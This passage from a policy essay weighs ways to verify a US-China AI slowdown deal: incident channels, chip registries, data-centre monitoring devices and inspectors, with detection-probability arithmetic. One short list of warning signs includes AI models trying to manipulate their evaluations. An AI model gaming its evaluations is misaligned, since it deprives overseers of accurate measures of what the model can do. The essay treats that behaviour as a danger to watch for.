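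The incident channel would be a stronger check if governments had to explain themselves after an incident. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes phasing in a structure that includes consultation and review after an incident. The structure would also include industry representatives, who have no role in the channel announced in September.

Wagman's pact without trust looks like a natural extension of this package. Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on warning signs, and specified kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. Wagman suggests five:

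- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in compute use
- practices that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing

The increase in compute use might be visible from outside, but only if it required new buildings or much more power. A verifier would need people inside the developers' organizations to observe the rest. The pact avoids the need for trust, but would still require some of the most intrusive checks in the fourth package.

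### Package 2: a chip registry and location checks

The second package adds declarations by chip owners, a shared registry and location checks. A verifier could then check compliance with a cap on each state's computing capacity, or with a ban on supplying chips to countries outside the agreement. It would not know what the registered chips were computing, and it could miss chips that had disappeared before registration began. Owners could start declaring their chips within about a year, but location hardware that could withstand tampering by a state would take longer.

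According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centers to register with their government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The blog compares this to the way governments have regulated foods such as eggs and milk for decades. The comparison is fair for a government supervising its own companies, but not for opening company records to a rival power, which food regulation does not require.

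The parties to a registry must also decide how much compute each may have. If Bogaart and colleagues' estimates of location apply to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 14.4 million are in the United States and 2 million in China. Freezing both countries at those levels would preserve a sevenfold American lead.

China would probably refuse a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, as *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues. Their earlier Lawfare essay argued that second place could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable military AI. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

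If the agreement instead capped each country at 5 million H100-equivalents, China could more than double its compute, while the United States would have to give up almost two-thirds of its own. The same registry could verify either rule, so better technology would not settle the dispute over which rule to adopt.

The two governments have sent conflicting signals on this package. Washington wants to track American chips abroad but has not offered to register its own chips with anyone else, and Beijing has resisted tracking that only Americans control. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington in his September essay to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China.

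Washington could loosen or tighten this link between a slowdown and chip controls in the coming months. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group describes US policy as at a crossroads between making deals with China and robustly enforcing chip controls, and expects something in between. If Washington pursues deals, it could offer chips in exchange for registration. Strict enforcement would remove that offer and give China another reason to rely on Huawei.

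### Package 3: devices in data centers and a shared cluster

The third package adds network taps or power sensors at declared sites, and a cluster that both sides trust to repeat samples of the work. It could verify a limit on the size of training runs, or a rule that certain sites may only run approved models. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a system, in which several different trusted machines would repeat the sampled work, and the host's records could link each step of a model's work to a time and to the hardware that performed it.

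An agreement like the one in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) would need this package because it would cap training compute. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China would sign. The cap would last five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

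Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Signatories would then have time to respond if an outsider began building one. But the notice period also limits how slow verification can be. If the shared cluster took six months to check a training run, a host could break the rule, announce its withdrawal and leave the agreement before the verifier found out. Finke also warns that if the agreement had a fixed end date, developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand, so the rules might have to cover preparations too.

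Estimates of when the devices could be ready differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives one to two years for similar technology, while Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on data centers to be possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. Friedman is more doubtful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, and reports that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, reporting integrity and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. One to two years is therefore better read as the time engineers would need with full funding and few setbacks.

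Neither government has addressed such devices in its public statements. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) connects them to the July request by AI company employees for tools to pace development. Amodo works on verification hardware, so it stands to benefit from that reading, and the employees did not endorse a particular device. Nvidia's support is less certain. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, notes that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented when other company heads endorsed a slower pace. Nvidia's support matters less for taps and power sensors, which other firms could build, than for features inside the chip.

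### Package 4: monitored sites, inspectors and evaluators

In the last package, states move their AI chips into monitored sites, inspectors work there, and evaluators work inside the developers. Only this package could verify a limit on AI research or on what models can do.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the strictest version. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, chips that the verifier cannot monitor reliably would stay switched off, with continuous checks to confirm it. Chip factories that nobody could track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this regime sufficient for the chips it covers because, in the worst case, somebody can cut the power to the whole building. This argument is convincing because it does not rely on unproven sensors. But a host would have to accept that some of its most expensive equipment might sit idle. Scher and colleagues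 also acknowledge that their draft would give up the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information.

Plan A would let development continue under a shared limit on capability. The two countries would send auditors to each other's licensed data centers and would raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would publish their training methods, while data centers that serve customers would stay private.

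If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing capacity added since it began, so that neither could race faster than before. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's sites without attacking the other's territory. Neither country would have to install a switch controlled by its rival, but each economy would depend on data centers its government could not defend.

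Plan A meets Salib's objection better than a freeze does, because other countries could catch up with the leader. Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would suit China, which is currently behind. For the same reason, it would be hard to get the US government to agree. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Plan A estimates only a 5 to 20 percent chance that it or something like it will happen.

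The plan's main technical gap is hidden compute. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 300,000, enough for about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. That is 300 times the strictest proposed limit on a training run. If all of these chips were in China, they would equal about 15 percent of the country's known compute. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That delay may be enough for a deal with a planned end, but it would not help an agreement that banned such training runs altogether.

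Better algorithms could shorten the decade. One commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* fears that researchers will find a way to build dangerous AI on modest hardware, and wants Chinese and American officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. Another replies that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret. Inspectors have to understand forbidden research to recognize it, so closer monitoring of research could help a state cheat later.

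Critics also doubt that the package settles enough. Friedman points out that the parties would still have to trust the declarations, the inspectors, the rules for classifying evidence and whoever resolves disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A creates transparency but lets bargaining power determine which training practices are banned. This is a serious problem for verification because an inspector cannot report a violation until the parties have agreed on the rule.

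Some of this package could begin before the monitoring devices in the third package are ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who question employees and check equipment by hand could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for large runs at known sites, since governments could train and send inspectors sooner than engineers could install the devices in every data center. The obstacle is that neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to admit the other's inspectors.

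### How the layers add up

Suppose satellites and other intelligence have a 50 percent chance of catching a certain violation, a registry with location checks has a 60 percent chance, and monitoring devices have a 70 percent chance. These figures are invented. If the three layers fail independently, the host escapes only when all of them fail, so the chance of detection is:

1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.7) = 1 − 0.06 = 0.94

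*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that such layering suits an arms-control agreement because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails the first time anyone catches it, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can keep trying.

However, the layers may not be independent. Location checks and some monitoring devices rely on secret keys stored in the chips, so a host that extracted the keys might be able to falsify the results of both. The table shows how much this could matter.

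| Situation | Calculation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---:|
| The three layers fail independently | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 94% |
| The registry misses everything that the devices miss | 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 | 85% |
| The host cheats at a hidden site with no devices | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 | 80% |
| The host knows how to defeat both the registry and the devices | 1 − 0.5 | 50% |

In the second case, the host's chance of escape rises from 6 to 15 percent. If a secret lead is worth four times the loss from being caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 80 percent to deter cheating, which is true only in the first two cases. A verifier should therefore choose layers that fail for different reasons. MIRI's use of several different machines to repeat the same work follows this principle, since a flaw in one design would be less likely to affect them all.

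Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If each of the three has a 5 percent chance of flagging an honest host, and their errors are independent, the host will trigger at least one alarm 14 percent of the time. The verifier could require alarms from at least two layers, which would cut false alarms to 0.7 percent but also reduce the chance of detecting a real violation from 94 to 65 percent. It could reasonably respond to one alarm with a question or a visit and require two for a formal accusation.

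### Whether to start with a weak system

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building an incomplete system first, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments become willing. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. A small system also lets a host country learn, when less is at stake, whether inspectors leak its secrets.

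The opposing worry is that weak checks give false confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a verifier cannot find hidden facilities, it monitors only the compute that hosts choose to show. Baker describes this problem in an early system for checking that states were not developing nuclear weapons. The system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections.

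Both sides can cite the Iraqi case. The failure persuaded governments to greatly strengthen inspections, and the stronger system has had no known major failure. According to Baker, every weapons program that the early system missed came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. But the major improvements came in the 1990s, more than two decades after the nonproliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968. A secret AI program might need only months, as in Gan's model, so there may be no time to strengthen an AI agreement after a first failure.

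Baker expects experts to recognize a weak system as weak. If so, a race to cheat is a greater danger than misplaced confidence, because each state would fear that the other was already cheating. This would be a problem if governments used the first package to support a full pause, but much less of one if they used it only to exchange incident reports. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the first rule should be.

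Suggestions for the first step vary. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* favors talks but says China is unlikely to make and keep robust safety commitments.

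A chip registry is the best mechanism to start early, even if it has gaps, because each month without one adds chips that a verifier may later have to search for. Power sensors, by contrast, would be no less useful if installed later. Governments could begin by recording new chips at the factory and postpone any limit on training until they had stronger checks. They would also have to agree on who could see the records, since China is unlikely to join a registry that the United States runs.

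The table below rates each package. The ratings are judgments based on the tests, statements and conduct described so far, and "unknown" means that no clear public signal exists.

| Package | Assurance | US signals | Chinese signals | European signals | Developer signals | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside monitoring and incident notices | Good for large, openly built sites; very low for what they compute | Good: proposed incident notices | Fairly good: agreed to the channel | Good: EU law already requires developers to report serious incidents | Good: Anthropic welcomes the channel | Governments choose what to report |
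| 2. Registry and location checks | Good for registered chips; low for missing ones | Mixed: wants to track chips abroad, offers no reciprocal access | Poor if the US runs it; unknown if mutual | Fair: collects data on sites' energy use, not on chips | Mixed: Nvidia will require checks of some foreign customers | Chips that disappeared before registration |
| 3. Devices and a shared cluster | Potentially high for large training runs at declared sites; unproven at full scale | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak support: employees want pacing tools but name no device | Unfinished technology and hidden sites |
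| 4. Monitored sites, inspectors and evaluators | Highest for declared sites and research; limited for hidden ones | Poor: officials oppose a moratorium, though they support company audits | Poor: no offer of foreign access | Partial: the EU can examine models, but not military ones | Partial: Anthropic admits evaluators it chooses | No consent to a rival's inspectors, and hidden compute |
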